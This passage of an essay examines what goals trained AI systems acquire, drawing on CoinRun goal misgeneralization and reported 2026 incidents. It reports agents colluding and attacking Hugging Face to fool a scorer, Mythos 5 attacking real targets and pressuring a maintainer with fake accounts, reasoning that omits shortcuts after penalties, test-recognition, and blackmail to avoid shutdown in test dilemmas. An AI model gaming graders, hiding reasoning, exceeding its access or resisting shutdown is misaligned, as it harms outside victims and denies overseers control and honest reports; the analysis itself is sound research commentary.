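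This person should now give an AI without the special circuits a 43% chance of developing goals about the world from its rewards, up from 30%. Someone who started with 5% for A, 65% for B and 30% for C would give it only about 7%. Both have learned something from the human case, but the large gap between their estimates comes from their starting beliefs. Evidence from a billion more people wouldn't close the gap, because they would all have the special circuits too.

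We can also know that something is possible without knowing how to do it. By 1800 chemists knew from natural diamonds that carbon can form diamond, but they didn't know how much heat and pressure this required, and nobody could make diamonds reliably until the 1950s. The natural stones were still useful because they justified the effort and gave chemists something to analyze. Turner and Pope want to use people in the same way, as evidence that sensory reward can yield goals about the real world and as a case to study.

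Brains and computers differ in thousands of ways, but only the differences that affect how goals form matter to the comparison. Critics sometimes say that AI systems won't have human-like concern because they haven't been through human evolution. Turner replied that this reasoning would also prove that planes can't fly. Under theory B, but not theory A, the special circuits are one of the differences that matter. Current AI systems learn without those circuits, so their behavior can help decide between the two theories, which studying more ordinary people can't do.

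## What goals have trained AI systems shown?

A trained system may aim at the outcome its designers wanted, at the score they used to measure that outcome, or at something else that correlated with both during training. We can tell these aims apart only where they lead to different choices, as with the furnace and the picture in the diamond room. Researchers have built some of these situations, and others arose by accident in 2026, when AI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked real people and companies.

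### The coin and the end of the level

An early experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agents still played the levels skillfully, but they tended to miss the coin and run to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

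These agents pursued neither the coin nor the reward, since running past the coin earned them nothing. This is slight evidence for Turner's view that reward need not become a system's goal. The result is less encouraging about whether designers can choose that goal. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so agents earned the same reward for pursuing either one, and reaching the end seems to have been easier to learn.

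More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place, and those agents were less likely to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level. That small change was enough for the agents to collect coins anywhere in the level. The designers had changed the agents' goal without changing the reward, much as Turner hoped to do by showing his robot shiny objects that weren't diamonds. But to do this, they had to know that training needed to separate the coin from the end of the level.

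CoinRun can't show whether an agent's goal is about the world. Everything that matters in the game is on the screen, so an agent that wants the coin will play exactly like one that wants an image of the coin. The agents may not have wanted to reach the end of the level either, but only had a habit of running right. Testing them on a level that ended on the left would help to separate these two explanations.

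### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to capture a "flag", a hidden piece of text, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

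Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. An early account in The Decoder had explained the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but the investigators found that within hours of making contact, the agents could already produce the flag for any task. However, the agents thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way. The scorer didn't actually make this check.

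The mistake makes the incident more informative because it shows that the agents' behavior depended on what they believed about the scorer. An agent that wanted only the flag already had it, and one that wanted to do what the testers had asked could have reported that the task was impossible. Many of these agents instead spent days looking for ways to make their cheating pass as honest work. Højmark and colleagues deliberately give models such beliefs in their test for reward-seeking, while here the agents formed one by themselves.

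It is still hard to say how much these agents wanted a passing score. Turner would count himself wrong about reward-seeking if a system regularly chose reward over finishing its task, but an agent with an impossible task doesn't have that choice. Similarly, an agent in a diamond room that can't make a diamond because the furnace is broken might put up the picture if it valued the image a little, even if it would much rather have a diamond. The agents mostly worked together on valid solutions in the first hours, so many of them may have turned to cheating only when honest work failed. A better test would give agents tasks they can solve with effort and an easy way to fool the scorer.

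The agents also had other reasons for joining the attack. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) lists finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials or tools that others could use. Wijk and colleagues say the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which seems odd if each wanted only its own passing score. But other agents had recruited these volunteers because they had little working time left, and reminded some of them that they had no chance of passing anyway, so the volunteers may have thought they had nothing to lose by helping.

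The term "experience-directed goal" doesn't quite fit these agents' pursuit of a score. Some of them arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after they themselves had submitted their work and stopped running. An agent that has stopped can't enjoy its score or even learn what it was. If these agents wanted a passing score, their goal was about what a computer would record, whether or not they ever found out. It was a goal about the world in the same sense as a person's desire to be famous after death. So an AI can have a world-directed goal that is no safer than a desire for a particular camera image.

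The agents may instead have had no such goal and simply repeated behavior that had brought reward before. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so reward may have strengthened some of this behavior long before the attack. The investigators covered only July 7 to 13 and couldn't run experiments on the internal model responsible for most of the activity. A good test of whether that model was pursuing the score or acting out of habit would have been to change what it believed about the scorer and see whether it lost interest in Hugging Face.

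METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind their most serious incidents and how training produced those motives. The second question matters more for the comparison with people. We have a rough idea of what the agents were trying to do, but we don't know which rewards, if any, taught them to do it.

### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

The investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from their chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. This text can reveal a lot. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. The ExploitGym agents also often stated their aims explicitly. At least a fifth of those in the investigators' data showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and in every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated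 scorer rather than people. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read that too.

Training can make this kind of evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which made it look better behaved, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

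This resembles Byrnes's worry that an AI penalized for lying will learn not to get caught. Training penalized the part of the behavior that the grader could read, and the model learned at least partly to leave that part out. If writing about a shortcut lowers the reward, training makes such writing less likely whatever the model's goals are, so this doesn't mean that the model wanted to deceive anyone.

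Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. These results are compatible because a system can learn to exploit a grader when it gets the chance without any wider plan to escape supervision.

### A real target

A model that cares about real people should behave differently when it thinks its actions will affect them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, came across some evidence about this in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. In a hacking exercise, it had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the model's internet access on and ran the test without the safeguards that Anthropic normally uses against hacking.

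Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no real harm resulted. As with ExploitGym, a faulty task was partly responsible. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that it had set up the exercise incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models toward more transgressive ideas.

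Mythos 5 might have attacked because it thought the software project was part of the exercise. AISI (2026) tested this by replaying the scenario in a simulation and telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The model attacked just as often, but when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

This is the closest thing in AI testing to the proposed version of the experience machine in which only the fate of the people outside changes. Mythos 5 may have given little or no weight to whether its target was real, which is the obvious interpretation, or it may not have believed what it was told. Suppose a model values completing the exercise at 1 and harming a real person at −10, and assigns probability p to the target being real. It will attack if 10p is less than 1, or p is below 0.1. If the warning raises p from 0.01 to 0.05,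 the model will still attack, even though it gives ten times as much weight to avoiding harm to a real person as to completing the exercise.

| | Before the warning | After the warning | If the model were sure the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm counts for 10, p rises from 0.01 to 0.05 | Attacks | Attacks | Doesn't attack |
| Harm counts for 10, p rises from 0.01 to 0.5 | Attacks | Doesn't attack | Doesn't attack |
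| Harm counts for 0 | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |

The first and last models respond to the warning in the same way, though only one cares about the person. To distinguish them, we need to know what each model believes when it acts.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the goals of trained AI systems. In the paper's replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

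These findings count against the idea that the model cared but was honestly mistaken. If it can work out, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, it has the relevant concept and enough information to apply it. We would suspect a person who acted this way of making an excuse. Many participants in the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang avoided finding out how their choice affected someone else, and a bad argument that nobody real is involved could serve the same purpose. But a model's answer to a direct question may not match what guided its behavior, because a question about harm draws attention to harm in a way that a long hacking task does not. The model might also have practiced on so many artificial tasks that it treats every target as artificial, without needing an excuse.

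An earlier set of incidents had almost the reverse setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Because they had been told something false, the attacks are poor evidence that they were indifferent to real victims. Similarly, a person who fires a gun after a film director has told them it is fake may care a great deal about the other actors.

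These cases fit a model whose behavior depends much more on its assigned task than on who might get hurt. This would not make the model experience-directed, because a goal of retrieving the protected data is about the state of a computer network. Mythos 5 may have had such a goal without caring about the person who maintained the software. The AISI replays did not show concern for other people, which is the world-directed goal that those who cite human compassion hope AI systems will have.

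### Good behavior in a test

Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the decline came from better training or from this awareness. We can't settle this by counting attacks, because either cause would reduce them.

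A similar problem arose with an earlier model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests but turned out to be recognizing the tests. This removes most of the evidence that the good score would otherwise provide, though it doesn't prove that the good behavior was an act, since a person can notice a hidden camera and still have no intention of stealing.

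By examining a model's internal activity, interpretability researchers can sometimes detect this awareness when the model doesn't mention it. The website monkfrom.earth summarizes a method that Anthropic published in May 2026. One part of the system describes a model's internal activity in English, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description, so the description has to contain real information. The method detected signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known set of coding tasks, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Claude rarely revealed the suspicion in its written reasoning.

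If these figures are right, ordinary use shows a model's goals better than tests do, because the model seldom suspects that anyone is grading it. But ordinary users rarely give a model a choice that would show whether its goal is the outcome or the score.

A model can also represent a test or its grader without having goals about them, such as winning the grader's approval. To look for such goals, researchers can alter a representation and see how the model's choices change. If weakening the representation of the grader makes the model stop trying to get its answers right, the grader was probably part of its goal. If the model keeps checking its answers just as carefully, it probably has another reason to get them right.

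In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four leading models in the role of a coding assistant inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research. This is reassuring about sabotage, but it is much weaker evidence about why the models behaved well. They could care whether the research succeeds, follow instructions by habit, expect to be watched or have no reason to interfere.

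### Lessons that carry over

A goal should affect what a system does in situations its training never covered, so one way to look for something like values in a model is to train it in one kind of situation and test it in a very different one.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by unethical means. In one, the model has the goal of serving American interests and learns from emails that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Other scenarios let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

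On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. To reduce this, the researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resists the temptation. They then tried examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons. Finally, they trained it on conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

| Training examples | Approximate amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior in the tests |
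|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists temptation and gives good reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about resisting temptation, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of safety tests. The advice was much less effective when the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and the misbehavior rate was then 19%.

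A habit of refusing certain offers can't easily explain this result, because the advice contained no such offers. The model seems to have learned something more general, such as a set of principles or an idea of what a decent assistant is like. Kutasov and colleagues favor an explanation based on character. They think the original model treated a dramatic scenario as the beginning of a story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In one test, misbehavior was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

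This makes the experiment weaker evidence of a goal about the world. A model could refrain from blackmailing Kyle, who is fictional, either because it cares about him or because it is good at continuing a story about an admirable AI. The original blackmail is equally weak evidence of a deep desire for survival, since the scenario gave the model its goal and the model often treated blackmail as a way to pursue it.

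The improvements also came mostly from imitating text rather than from reward, so they bear more on whether designers can choose a model's values than on whether sensory reward can produce them. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues did use reward, giving several models further reinforcement learning to make them less harmful. The earlier improvements survived, and the models kept improving. But those rewards favored good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, as the ExploitGym agents' training may have.

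Values can also fail to carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models trained in other ways. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

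Lindsey's statement is consistent with the experiments, in which several kinds of training carried over badly to new situations and a few carried over well. Kutasov and colleagues found the kinds that worked well by trying many versions and keeping those that did best on tests very different from the training examples. These tests covered only a small part of what a model might face, so a new kind of situation could still bring out behavior they hadn't revealed.

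The attack by Mythos 5 may be such a case. Anthropic had applied its new methods to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 until the paper came out in May 2026. If it also used them for Mythos 5, they didn't stop the model from deceiving a real person two months after the paper. Many stories portray blackmail as wrong, so a model can easily recognize that a decent assistant wouldn't do it. In a hacking exercise, the model is told to break into systems, and it has to notice for itself when the next target belongs to someone who never agreed to take part.
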